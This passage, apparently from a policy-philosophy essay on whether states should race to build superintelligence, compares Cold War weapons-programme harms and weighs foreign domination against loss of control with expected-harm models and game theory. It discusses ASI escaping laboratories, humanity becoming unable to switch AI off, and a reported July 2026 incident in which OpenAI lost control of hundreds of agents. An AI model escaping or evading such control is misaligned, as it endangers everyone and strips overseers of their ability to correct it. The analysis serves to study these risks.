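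*Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), an official history, rejects both parts of this explanation. The wind at the altitudes that mattered was within about ten degrees of the forecast, a normal error. On the yield, Kunkle and Ristvet cite a message of 18 February 1954 in which the bomb's designers warned that 15 megatons was possible, though unlikely. This contradicts Restricted Data (2013), a blog by the historian Alex Wellerstein, which gives 6 megatons as the maximum that anyone had predicted. Kunkle worked for the laboratory that designed the bomb and Ristvet for a Pentagon agency, so they might be inclined to defend the scientists' competence. But the message also makes the decision to go ahead harder to excuse, because it shows that officials had been warned of the danger.

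Kunkle and Ristvet argue that even a bomb of the expected size would have contaminated the islands, and they blame a mistaken theory of fallout. After a similar test in 1952, scientists could account for only about 5 per cent of the radioactive debris, and some concluded that the rest had stayed in the stratosphere. The planners did not fully trust this theory, but their model for Bravo still assumed that dangerous fallout would come only from debris below the stratosphere, in a column 15 miles wide. The cloud actually spread to about 100 miles across, and coarse coral particles fell from it within hours.

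The planners had known of several ways to reduce the danger:

- **Using a barge.** Exploding a bomb on a barge in deep water threw up less coral. They did this for four of the six tests in the series, but kept Bravo on the reef because it needed so many instruments.
- **Moving the islanders first.** The scientists and officers running the tests thought this unnecessary, and the military command for the Pacific considered it politically undesirable. A scientist had warned in 1953 that nobody could ever be sure that fallout would miss inhabited islands.
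- **Keeping ships ready for an evacuation.** The Pacific command declined to provide any, so the test organisers had to plan on using their own security ships.

Hurry does not explain these choices well. The bomb was ready early and the winds were somewhat better on 27 and 28 February, but the organisers had orders to wait until 1 March. Evacuating the islanders for a few weeks would have added little to an operation already more than a year in preparation. The planners' main errors were to trust a poor model and to give little weight to the people downwind.

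Kunkle and Ristvet estimate that about 665 islanders received excessive radiation. The United States evacuated 236 islanders and 28 American servicemen, but the people of Rongelap, one of the worst-hit atolls, had to wait two days. Fallout also landed on the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat 14 miles outside the official danger area, which the United States had drawn to keep out spies rather than to mark where fallout might land. One of the crew died that September of a liver illness that the radiation may have aggravated. The United States paid Japan $2 million in January 1955, but gave the exposed islanders nothing until the mid-1960s.

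Few of these victims were American, though the United States governed the Marshall Islands as a United Nations trust territory and was responsible for their people. The damage to the United States was mainly diplomatic. The test caused a crisis with Japan, an important ally, and prompted worldwide calls for a moratorium on testing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a moratorium because they thought it would endanger the American lead in nuclear weapons. By their reasoning, Bravo endangered the lead it was meant to extend, because it strengthened the campaign for a moratorium. But the test series also brought a large military gain by showing that the United States could build megaton bombs weighing less than 10,000 pounds.

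### Uranium miners and downwinders

In 1948 the Atomic Energy Commission promised to buy all the uranium ore anyone mined, at a guaranteed price. Several thousand men, many of them Navajo, went to work in mines on the Colorado Plateau, where they breathed radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the rock.

The danger was already known. *Begay v. United States* (Copple, 1984), the judgment in a lawsuit by the miners, quotes a 1952 government report that miners in the Erz Mountains of central Europe had been known for centuries to die young with damaged lungs. Early surveys found even more radon in American mines than in the European ones. Some scientists still doubted that the doses were high enough to cause cancer, but in 1951 two researchers showed that radon's decay products stick to dust and lodge in the lungs, which raised the estimated dose 76-fold.

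Officials knew by 1951 that ventilation lowered radon levels in uranium mines. Yet most small mines had no ventilation until the 1960s or later, and the federal government did not set an enforceable limit on miners' radon exposure until 1967. By 1990, 410 of about 4,100 miners in a government study had died of lung cancer. Researchers would normally have expected about 75 such deaths, so the excess was about one miner in twelve.

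The evidence is mixed on whether the government sacrificed the miners for speed. Copple accepted something like this explanation, writing that the government needed a "constant, uninterrupted and reliable flow" of uranium for urgent purposes of national security. But ACHRE found no evidence that officials had relied on national security when they decided not to act. It judged that ventilation would have been fairly cheap and might have made it easier to recruit miners. A Colorado official reportedly said in 1960 that 98 per cent of the mines would have to suspend work under one proposed limit, so a strict limit might have cut production for a time. But in 1959 the AEC began inspecting the mines it owned and closing sections until the operators had fixed them, and radon levels improved dramatically within ten months.

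The AEC said it had no legal authority over private mines. That had not stopped its New York office from making contractors meet a safety limit for beryllium, another metal used in bombs, which had poisoned factory workers and people living nearby. ACHRE suggests that the AEC acted on beryllium because of publicity, since beryllium made people ill quickly and newspapers reported it, while lung cancer among uranium miners took ten years or more to appear. When the New York office wanted to treat uranium the same way, the AEC took uranium buying away from it.

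Secrecy also kept miners from protecting themselves. To get into the mines, government researchers promised the owners not to alarm the men by telling them of the danger. The Harvard Crimson's *US Failed to Reveal Radiation Hazards* (1989) reported Senate staff findings that the AEC had also not warned large numbers of weapons factory workers about potentially dangerous exposures, mainly during the rapid expansion of 1947 to 1954.

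Fallout from tests in Nevada affected many more people. The government carried out 100 nuclear tests there at or above ground level between 1951 and 1962. It later learned to test underground, which kept most of the radioactive material out of the air, though some still leaked. In 1990 Congress created a scheme to compensate people who had developed certain diseases after exposure. The Congressional Research Service's *The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA)* gives these totals for August 2026:

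| Group | Claims approved | Compensation approved |
|---|---|---|
| People downwind of tests | 31,175 | $1,753 million |
| Uranium workers | 9,812 | $980 million |
| Participants at test sites | 5,837 | $429 million |
| People living near radioactive waste | 5,170 | $235 million |
| Total | 51,994 | $3,397 million |

These claim counts don't measure how many people the weapons programme made ill. Downwinders have to show only that they were in a listed area at the right time and later developed a listed cancer, and many would have had cancer anyway. Other victims may have died without making a claim. The evidence of harm is much stronger for the miners, because researchers could compare their death rate with the normal one.

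### Sverdlovsk and Goldsboro

The Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons for decades before the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, so the leak was hardly the result of a crash programme. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* recounts that workers at a military anthrax plant removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. The machines ran for several hours without it, and spores drifted over a ceramics factory and a nearby town. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths, while witnesses put the deaths at about 105. The true number is unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (Sahl, Pearson and colleagues, 2016) calls it one of the largest known human anthrax outbreaks.

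The missing safeguard was very simple, and nobody seems to have left it out to save time. The accident resulted from ordinary carelessness with a deadly material. The authorities then blamed contaminated meat, which hid from the public how the victims had caught the disease. They had a strong motive to lie, because the Soviet Union had joined a treaty banning biological weapons and the truth would have exposed the whole programme.

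The American nuclear force had its own accidents. On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through several of the steps needed to explode. Parker Jones, a weapons safety specialist at Sandia National Laboratories, later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. The United States kept armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. It stopped in 1968, after crashes in Spain and Greenland had scattered plutonium.

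The flights made American retaliation more certain, but every flight with live bombs also risked an accident. If the bomb at Goldsboro had exploded, it would have done far more damage than any accident that did happen. The casualty figures therefore understate the risks of these programmes.

### The missile gap

Officials could also be wrong about the emergency itself. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, many Americans feared that it was far ahead in long-range missiles. In 1958 American intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union might have 500 within a few years. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 campaign for president. President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, partly because of photographs from secret spy flights that he could not publish.

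By September 1961, with the help of the first spy satellites, the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, so the missile gap was in America's favour. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Historians often cite the Soviet Union's inferiority in long-range missiles as one reason its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent shorter-range ones to Cuba in 1962. If they are right, the American build-up helped to provoke the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War.

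The analysts' error was understandable, because they knew little about Soviet missile bases and Khrushchev boasted of weapons he did not have. Intelligence sometimes underestimated the threat too. The CIA had thought the first Soviet atomic bomb would most likely come in 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. Governments can err in either direction, but they can correct an exaggerated estimate only if they keep looking for evidence against it and are willing to slow down when they find it.

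### Did the programmes prevent something worse?

Supporters of the programmes can accept all this and still think they were worth it. The Soviet threat was real. Stalin had imposed communist governments on eastern Europe, blockaded West Berlin in 1948 and approved North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. If the United States had given up nuclear weapons while he built them, it would have had to rely on his restraint. Supporters also credit nuclear deterrence with preventing a full-scale war between the two superpowers, which were enemies for more than 40 years but never fought one.

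If they are right, the benefit could easily exceed the harm. The Second World War killed more than 50 million people. If nuclear weapons lowered the chance of another war on that scale by one percentage point, the weapons saved 500,000 lives on average, far more than the deaths documented here.

But nuclear weapons also made a much worse war possible. If they raised the chance of a war that would kill 500 million people by a tenth of a percentage point, they added 500,000 expected deaths, which cancels the gain. Nobody can measure either probability that accurately. The Cold War happened only once, and peace has other possible explanations. The political scientist John Mueller argued that the memory of the Second World War would have been enough to deter the great powers from fighting another. Luck may also have helped prevent a nuclear war.

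How much harm the programmes did also depends on what they are compared with. Having no nuclear weapons while the Soviet Union built them might have been disastrous for the United States, but an agreement to limit them might have been better for both countries if each could have trusted the other to keep it. In April 1954 the Joint Chiefs argued that the Soviet Union could use a test moratorium to catch up and then break it. That was a serious worry, but in 1963 the two countries agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. Both continued to test underground, and neither lost its deterrent.

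A third comparison, with the same programmes run more carefully, is the most useful for judging the safeguards because it doesn't require us to know whether deterrence kept the peace. During the Second World War, cooling Hanford's fuel for longer would have delayed the bomb, so the programme had to choose between speed and safety. But it seems very unlikely that ventilating the mines, moving the people of Rongelap before the test or cancelling the Green Run would have made the United States less able to deter an attack. Even if the emergency was real and deterrence justified the weapons, harm that the country could have avoided while still building them fails the necessity condition.

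### What the cases can show about AI

The record gives good reason to expect a government in an AI race to discount dangers to its own people, whatever the explanation. Officials repeatedly did so even when they knew of a remedy that required little sacrifice. Secrecy made this easier in both a democracy and a dictatorship, so a secret national project to build ASI would deserve particular suspicion. More encouragingly, the improvements at Hanford after 1947 show that a weapons programme can become much safer without giving up its purpose.

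The record does not show that the weapons programmes did more harm than good, or that they were self-defeating. The United States emerged from the Cold War with its independence and institutions intact. A defender of an AI race could fairly say that the country might do so again, with harm that later generations would regret but accept.

However, none of these cases involved a device that could endanger all humanity by acting on its own, leaving aside the wartime question of whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. A nuclear war might have destroyed civilisation, but people would have had to fight it. The tank at Mayak could not resist repair, and the authorities could move people out of the path of its fallout. We therefore cannot use Cold War history to estimate how likely people are to lose control of an ASI.

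We also cannot infer from the Cold War record how careful governments would be to avoid losing control of an ASI. The people who ran the weapons programmes seldom lived beside the mines or downwind of the tests, whereas an uncontrolled ASI would also threaten the officials who ordered it. That should make them more cautious if they believe in the danger. But if they underestimated it as badly as the planners of Castle Bravo underestimated fallout, there might be nowhere to evacuate people to. The Cold War programmes could do serious harm and still be justified because the harm was limited, and a defender of racing cannot assume the same limit for ASI.

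## Which is worse, domination by a rival state or loss of control of AI?

A race may make domination by a rival less likely and loss of control more likely. Whether that is worth it depends on how bad each outcome would be, and people disagree about that. Andreessen ranks Chinese domination as the greatest danger of AI, while someone who expects an uncontrolled ASI to kill everyone may think no government could be as bad.

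### The break-even rule

Racing lowers expected harm only if the fall in the chance of domination, times the badness of domination, exceeds the rise in the chance of loss of control, times the badness of loss of control. If *a* is the fall, *b* is the rise, and *D* and *L* are the badness of domination and of loss of control, racing lowers expected harm only if:

*a* × *D* > *b* × *L*

If racing does raise the chance of losing control, this is the same as requiring *L*/*D* to be less than *a*/*b*.

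In an example with invented numbers, racing cuts the chance of domination from 30 to 10 per cent and raises the chance of loss of control from 5 to 15 per cent. The fall is 20 percentage points and the rise is 10, so racing reduces expected harm only if loss of control is less than twice as bad as domination. The table scores domination as 100 units of harm.

| Badness of loss of control | Expected harm without a race | Expected harm with a race |
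|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35 | 25 |
| 150 | 37.5 | 32.5 |
| 200 | 40 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 160 |

Racing can at most reduce the chance of domination to zero. If that chance starts at 30 per cent and loss of control is more than 30 times as bad as domination, even a race that was certain to prevent domination would not justify adding one percentage point to the risk of losing control.

The simple rule also leaves out other risks of racing. Suppose the race in the example adds five percentage points to the chance of a dictatorship at home, which would be as bad as a foreign one. The total chance of dictatorship then falls by only 15 points, and racing is worthwhile only if loss of control is less than one and a half times as bad as dictatorship. Including the risk of war would lower that limit further.

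Nobody knows the probabilities, least of all how much racing raises the risk of losing control. But the rule shows what a defender of racing has to believe. The higher the ratio of *L* to *D*, the more racing must reduce the risk of domination to be justified.

### What domination could mean

Domination might mean only that China could dictate terms on trade or Taiwan while Americans kept their own government, or it could mean occupation, a police state or mass killing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that a country that alone had superintelligence might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. That conquest was about as bad as conquests get. By some estimates, the population of central Mexico fell by 90 per cent over the following century, mainly because of diseases the Spanish had brought. Even so, the conquered people were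 not wiped out, and more than a million and a half people still speak the Aztecs' language.

Bauschard thinks people who warn of Chinese domination give too little support for the claim. Amodei, for example, has written that Chinese projects could "militarily dominate democracies" with weapons such as AI-driven drones. Bauschard replies that a country with a better model would still need minerals, factories and trained engineers to build the drones, and that its advantage would have to last long enough to matter. This is a good objection to treating any Chinese lead as a catastrophe, but it is weaker against a lead in ASI, since Aschenbrenner expects ASI to automate the factories too.

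The Chinese themselves might be among those who would suffer most from Chinese domination, since 1.4 billion people could lose any prospect of a freer government. People in allied countries would also have much to fear. Elsewhere, some people might notice little change if one distant superpower replaced another. An uncontrolled ASI could threaten all of these groups, as well as the rulers of whichever country built it.

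### Could a tyranny last for ever?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for desirable development. This includes disasters that people survive. His 2002 list included both a badly programmed superintelligence and a repressive totalitarian world government. If such a government lasted forever, humanity might lose most of the good it could have achieved, much as it would if it died out.

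Past tyrannies have not lasted for ever. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that succession was one of their main weaknesses. After Stalin and Mao died, their successors ruled less harshly. Communist leaders could also see that freer countries were richer, and some lost faith in their own system. Caplan feared that a totalitarian world government would last much longer, because its leaders would have no freer countries to compare it with. He estimated a 5 per cent chance that such a government would emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He also thought that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

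AI could help a tyranny with both problems. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that AI surveillance might make a totalitarian regime "unshakable". In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a ruler could entrust his aims to AI systems that outlive him. By keeping many copies and checking them against each other, the systems could prevent those aims from drifting, perhaps for millions of years. Economic growth could also put the regime beyond challenge. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner thinks it plausible that ASI would let economies grow by tens of per cent a year. At 30 per cent, an economy would be almost 14 times as large after a decade.

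Anthropic offers some present-day evidence from Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications. It argues that human officers alone could not have achieved repression on this scale. But China also recruited tens of thousands of extra police in the region, so the technology has so far made enforcers more effective rather than replacing them.

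The worst kind of tyranny, a permanent one, would have to be extraordinarily stable. A regime with a 1 per cent chance of falling each year would have about an even chance of lasting 69 years, and almost no chance of lasting a thousand. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, it would need to cut the yearly risk to about 0.07 per cent. It would also have to keep control of its AI systems throughout, and a regime that had rushed to build them might well fail to do so.

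### Why recovery matters

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thinks the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he supposes most people believe the opposite. The second war would eliminate the chance that survivors rebuild and that civilisation, which is only a few thousand years old, lasts for a very long time.

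By the same reasoning, conquest is much less bad than extinction if the conquered can recover, since extinction is permanent. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided the last of Poland in 1795, but Poland regained its independence in 1918. It later spent more than 40 years under communist rule, which ended in 1989.

Parfit's argument relies on the idea that it would be bad if future generations never existed. Someone who rejects this idea and counts only harm to people now alive has less reason to care about recovery in the distant future. But extinction would still kill more than eight billion people. It would be less bad than tyranny only if the tyranny killed nearly as many or made life worse than death for much of the world.

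Losing control of AI need not mean extinction, either. OpenAI lost control of hundreds of agents in July 2026, and the world recovered easily. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a slower process in which companies and armies come to depend on AI so heavily that people cannot switch it off without ruin. People might survive this for a long time, even in comfort, though they would no longer govern themselves. But Hendrycks and colleagues think there may be only one chance to get it right with a runaway ASI.

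Under the break-even rule, whether racing is worthwhile depends heavily on how likely domination is to be permanent. Suppose that permanent tyranny would be 90 per cent as bad as extinction, and that we ignore harms from which people would recover. If loss of control always meant extinction, racing would be worthwhile in the invented example only if domination had more than a 56 per cent chance of being permanent. If loss of control led to extinction only half the time, the threshold would be 28 per cent.

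Someone who thinks AI would make foreign tyranny permanent, and that people could probably recover from losing control of AI, therefore has a reasonable case for racing. With ASI, it seems more likely that the tyranny would eventually end and that people could not recover from losing control, because a tyranny lasts only while everything that sustains it keeps working, whereas extinction is permanent.

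### When building ASI looks rational

Katzke and Futerman oppose a race, but one of their examples supports building ASI. They are responding to the political scientist Nathan Sears, who argued that a threat to humanity is also a threat to every state, because no state can outlive humanity. They agree, but answer that a state may face another, more likely threat.

In their example, the United States is close to building ASI and believes it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling it and a 10 per cent chance of losing control, which would put human survival at risk. It also believes that if it refrains, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build ASI and either lose control of it or gain a decisive military advantage. A state that cares only about its own survival regards these outcomes as equally bad, so it builds ASI because a 10 per cent risk of disaster is better than a 20 per cent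 risk.

This is a large concession to defenders of racing. A rational, well-informed government could knowingly run a one-in-ten risk of human extinction, so the danger of ASI doesn't by itself show that the government has made a mistake. Katzke and Futerman can still argue that both countries would be better off if neither built ASI, but a government that expects its rival to build it doesn't have that choice.

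The conclusion is less secure if extinction is worse than domination. Suppose that building ASI would stop China from doing so, and that China would have the same 10 per cent chance of losing control. The 20 per cent risk from refraining then consists of an 18 per cent chance of domination and a 2 per cent chance of loss of control. Building removes the chance of domination but raises the chance of loss of control by 8 percentage points, so it is better only if loss of control is less than 2.25 times as bad as domination. If China instead had a 50 per cent chance of losing control, the overall chance of loss of control would be 10 per cent either way, and building would be better however bad extinction was.

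Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that, from humanity's point of view, human survival matters more than American security. They mention Arthur Compton, a leading physicist in the American atomic bomb project, as someone who took that view to an extreme.

### Could the bomb ignite the atmosphere?

During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the scientists designing the bomb, took the train to Michigan to consult Compton, who was on holiday there. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates the visit to July 1943, though other accounts put it a year earlier.

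Compton was a good person to ask because, according to Physics Today's *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, he was the leading expert on how very hot air cools. He later recalled thinking that it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending human life. But he and Oppenheimer feared that Germany was building a bomb too, so they continued the project while their colleagues investigated the danger.

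The physicist Hans Bethe soon found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. A 1946 report by Teller and two colleagues, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, concluded that the air would always lose more energy through radiation than it gained from fusion. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions and found that the losses were at least 1.6 times the gains, even at temperatures far beyond those any planned bomb could produce. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and they had little experimental evidence.

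The famous risk threshold comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. She reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the world had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated risk was slightly lower. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the threshold as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

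There are good reasons to doubt the threshold. Bethe thought that Buck, who had no scientific training, had completely misunderstood Compton. He insisted there had never been a three-in-a-million chance, because ignition was "simply impossible". Nautilus also questions how much of the interview took place, since many of Buck's quotations closely match Compton's 1956 memoir. The remark about the Nazis is more credible because it also appears in the memoir, but the memoir gives no numerical limit. Compton wrote there that the scientists must never make the bomb unless they firmly concluded that it could not explode the air or the sea.

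Bethe may have remembered the matter as simpler than it was. In 1982 he said he had not believed in the danger "from the first minute". But Bethe (1946) called public concern about a chain reaction in the air or water "very well taken", and thought it necessary to examine the possibility in great detail. At the first test in July 1945, the chemist James Conant was so stunned by the flash that he thought for a moment the atmosphere had caught fire.

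Compton's attitude is striking because he was willing to use nuclear weapons. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) describes how Compton wanted to keep them away from totalitarian governments and proposed a world police force armed with atomic bombs. He supported using the bomb against Japan without first demonstrating it in an uninhabited place. If we can trust his memoir, he thought Nazi rule was a terrible evil but extinction was much worse.

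The story is an imperfect guide to AI because Bethe and his colleagues could apply well-understood physics to one explosion, whereas nobody can yet calculate whether people will keep control of an ASI. Their answer convinced nearly everyone who understood it. Compton demanded a firm conclusion that the catastrophe could not happen, and applying that standard to ASI would rule out building it for now, whoever was ahead.

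### "Better dead than Red"

Hendrycks and colleagues interpret the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" to mean that losing to the communists would be worse than risking nuclear war. They expect similar reasoning to tempt officials in an AI race to accept a double-digit risk of losing control. Alexandr Wang, who bought the "AI War" advertisement, co-wrote the paper, but it opposes a race for superintelligence and proposes that rivals deter one another with threats of sabotage.

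Hendrycks and colleagues contrast the slogan with Compton's threshold of three in a million, and want society's tolerance for risk to stay close to that figure. A 10 per cent risk is more than 33,000 times as large. They compare several powers taking such gambles to "global Russian roulette". If two countries each built an ASI with an independent 10 per cent chance of escaping, the chance that at least one would escape would be 19 per cent, slightly higher than the one-in-six risk in Russian roulette.

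The contrast is less sharp than they make it. They treat Buck's doubtful figure as fact, and they place the scientists' fear after Germany's defeat. In fact, Compton and Oppenheimer discussed the danger when a German bomb still seemed possible, which is why Compton compared it with Nazi slavery. Germany had surrendered by the time of the test, so nobody then had to choose between Hitler and a risk to the atmosphere.

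Taken literally, the slogan ranks communist rule as worse than death, so that *L* is smaller than *D*. Few people in eastern Europe can have thought so, since most went on with their lives, and their countries later became independent. But the slogan could also mean that death is much worse than communist rule, and that a small risk of death is still worth accepting to avoid a large risk of conquest. People who fight for their country reason this way, which is consistent with the break-even rule.

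Bertrand Russell and the American philosopher Sidney Hook argued about this in 1958. Russell had earlier suggested threatening or even attacking the Soviet Union before it became too strong, but by then he thought a communist world would be less bad than the end of mankind. Hook thought free countries had to be willing to risk nuclear war, and that their willingness would probably prevent both war and surrender.

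Hook makes a serious argument for nuclear deterrence, but it doesn't transfer easily to an AI race. A country that makes a nuclear threat hopes never to carry it out. It runs some risk of an accidental war, but expects to use its weapons only if the enemy attacks. A country that builds an ASI it may not be able to control takes that risk even if its rival backs down, and its willingness to die doesn't make the ASI safer.

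### Causing a catastrophe and failing to prevent one

The break-even rule counts harm the same no matter who causes it. Many people think this is a mistake. A surgeon may not kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. If an American ASI escaped and killed people, the United States would have caused their deaths. If the United States held back and China used ASI to conquer other countries, China would be the main wrongdoer, though the United States would have failed to stop it.

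We can represent this view by counting a harm that a government causes as, say, twice as bad as one it fails to prevent. In the invented example, racing would then be worthwhile only if loss of control was less bad than domination. Without the extra weight, loss of control only had to be less than twice as bad. McMahan's stricter standard for harming bystanders has a similar effect.

One difficulty with applying the distinction here is that some philosophers reject it altogether. James Rachels compared a man who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance with one who means to do so, finds the child already drowning and watches him die. Rachels thought they behaved equally badly. The comparison may show only that a wicked motive can make the distinction unimportant, but it is still a reason not to assume that inaction is innocent.

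A government also has a special duty to defend its citizens. Like a bodyguard who lets his client die, it can't excuse a failure to protect them by saying that someone else did the harm. This duty strengthens the case for protecting Americans from a foreign conqueror, but it applies just as much to protecting them from an American ASI.

Finally, nobody racing to ASI intends it to escape. Governments do many things they know will cause some deaths, such as building roads, and nobody considers this murder. But governments must keep such risks reasonable, and a large chance of killing everyone is hard to defend as an ordinary side effect, even if the aim is good.

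The distinction therefore gives a government some reason to demand more than the break-even rule does, but it is unlikely to settle the matter. If racing would eliminate a 90 per cent chance of permanent tyranny and add a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, refusing to race merely to avoid causing that added risk oneself would look self-indulgent.

### People who did not agree to the risk

About four-fifths of the world's people live in neither the United States nor China. They would bear the risk if either country lost control of an ASI, but they have no vote in either one. Americans can at least try to elect a government that will slow down AI development.

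Imposing a risk on people without their consent is sometimes acceptable. We let drivers put pedestrians in some danger because the risk to each person is small, most people benefit from roads, and the law makes drivers take care and pay for damage. An ASI race lacks several of these features. The risk may be large, and nobody could compensate the victims of extinction, whereas the United States could at least pay Japan for the harm that the Castle Bravo nuclear test did to its fishermen.

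A defender of racing could answer that a race might be in other people's interests even though nobody has asked them. Someone in Taiwan might accept a slightly higher risk of losing control of AI in exchange for a much lower risk of Chinese rule. Restraint would also expose people to a danger they had not chosen. If racing improved everyone's prospects, each person would have a reason to agree to it, and the lack of a formal vote would matter less.

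A race is unlikely to improve everyone's prospects equally. In the invented example, an American might think loss of control would be one and a half times as bad as Chinese domination, in which case the break-even rule says she should favour a race. Someone in a distant neutral country might fear loss of control just as much, but think Chinese domination would be only a quarter as bad for him as for her. For him, loss of control would be six times as bad as domination, so the race would make his prospects worse. By racing, the United States would endanger him for a benefit that goes mostly to others.

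Compton once asked General Groves whether he would put the welfare of the United States above that of mankind. According to Byers, Groves replied that the welfare of man must come first, but challenged Compton to name any agency that could do more for mankind than the United States. He may have been sincere, and many people outside America did benefit from its power. But his answer left Americans to decide what was good for everyone else. The former defence analyst Daniel Ellsberg found no evidence that the bomb's scientists had asked even their own civilian leaders to consider whether it might ignite the atmosphere.

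A government could take consent seriously without getting the approval of every person on Earth, which would be impossible. It could tell other governments what it thought the risks were, let their experts examine its safety measures, and give weight to their objections. Secrecy would make all of this harder.

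## Does the objection still hold if the rival races anyway?

A defender of racing can answer that the United States controls only its own laboratories. If China will build ASI regardless, the risk of losing control remains even if the United States holds back, and avoiding it then depends on Chinese developers, who may be less careful. An ASI that escaped from a laboratory in Shanghai would threaten Americans as much as one that escaped in California. If the Chinese developers kept control, the United States would face the domination it had feared.

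The best reply to the objection is that the rival will race anyway. Someone who makes this reply can accept that racing is dangerous and dispute only that holding back is safer. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post that disputes the reply, quotes an advocate as saying "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." The advocate thinks that no treaty could be enforced and that the loser could not retaliate.

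### Adding up the risk from every developer

To answer the reply, a critic has to compare the total risk from all developers if the United States races with the total risk if it does not. Suppose, using invented numbers, that China is certain to build ASI if the United States holds back, and would have a 20 per cent chance of losing control of it. If the United States races, it has a 50 per cent chance of finishing first, and a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it does. The total chance of loss of control is then half of 10 per cent plus half of 20 per cent, or 15 per cent. Racing lowers the chance of loss of control from 20 to 15 per cent and the chance of Chinese domination from 80 to 40 per cent, so on these numbers the objection fails.

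But American racing might also make China hurry. If it raised China's chance of losing control from 20 to 35 per cent, the total chance of losing control would be 22.5 per cent, slightly more than if the United States had held back. The chance of domination would still fall from 80 to 32.5 per cent. By the break-even rule, racing would be worthwhile unless loss of control was more than 19 times as bad as domination.

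These examples are persuasive mainly because they assume that China is certain to build ASI. Suppose instead that China would have only a 30 per cent chance of building it if the United States held back. Restraint would then leave a 6 per cent chance of loss of control and a 24 per cent chance of domination. The hurried race would make both outcomes more likely. So the reply depends on what China would do if the United States slowed down, and China's rapid development of AI while the United States is doing the same does not show what that would be.

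The examples also assume that the contest ends when one country has ASI. If the loser also built its own, there would be two systems that might escape. To stop its rival from finishing, the winner would need a decisive military advantage, and even that might not be enough.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

People who think a race is unavoidable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had raced. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du describe it this way in University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026). They write that Washington fears slowing down would let China catch up, while Beijing fears it would leave China further behind.

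Katzke and Futerman think an ASI race is a trust dilemma instead. Each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race only if the other races. The table gives payoffs for both games, with the American payoff first in each pair. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters for telling the games apart.

| Choices | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma | Katzke and Futerman's table as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
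| Both hold back | 3, 3 | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| US holds back, China races | 0, 4 | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |
| US races, China holds back | 4, 0 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Both race | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing gives the United States 4 rather than 3 if China holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if China races. In the trust dilemma, if China holds back, racing gives the United States 2 rather than the 10 it would get by also holding back.

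The printed table does not match Katzke and Futerman's description of the game. Read in the usual way, it gives a country 2 for holding back while its rival races and only 1 for racing too. Holding back would then be best whatever the rival did, so there would be no dilemma. Swapping the two middle entries produces the game they describe, which is the one in the trust dilemma column. They may have put the other player's payoff first. The error does not affect their argument, which relies on the description.

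With the corrected numbers, the United States should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that China will. This is why Katzke and Futerman believe that even imperfect checks on compliance could be enough. But the threshold is this low because they value mutual restraint at 10. If they valued it at 3, the chance would have to be more than one in two.

The defender's reply holds in both games, because the best response to a rival that races is to race. Katzke and Futerman's argument is about how two countries could avoid starting a race, and it gives neither country a reason to hold back once the other has committed to racing. To give such a reason, a critic needs a game in which restraint is the better response to a rival that races.

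### When restraint pays against a racing rival

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) look for such conditions. They come to the question as critics of racing. One of them, Leonard Dung, also co-wrote *Against racing to AGI*, and two work at the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence until it can be built safely.

In their model, each of two states either races or pauses. Four quantities decide what each should do:

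- **The capability gap** (Δ) is how far the leader is ahead.
- **The winner's advantage** (*W*) runs from 0, if the loser shares fully in the benefits, to 1, if the winner takes everything.
- **The cost of uncontrolled ASI** (*C*) measures how bad a catastrophe would be for both states, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1.
- **Uncertainty** (σ) determines how easily the state that is behind can win anyway.

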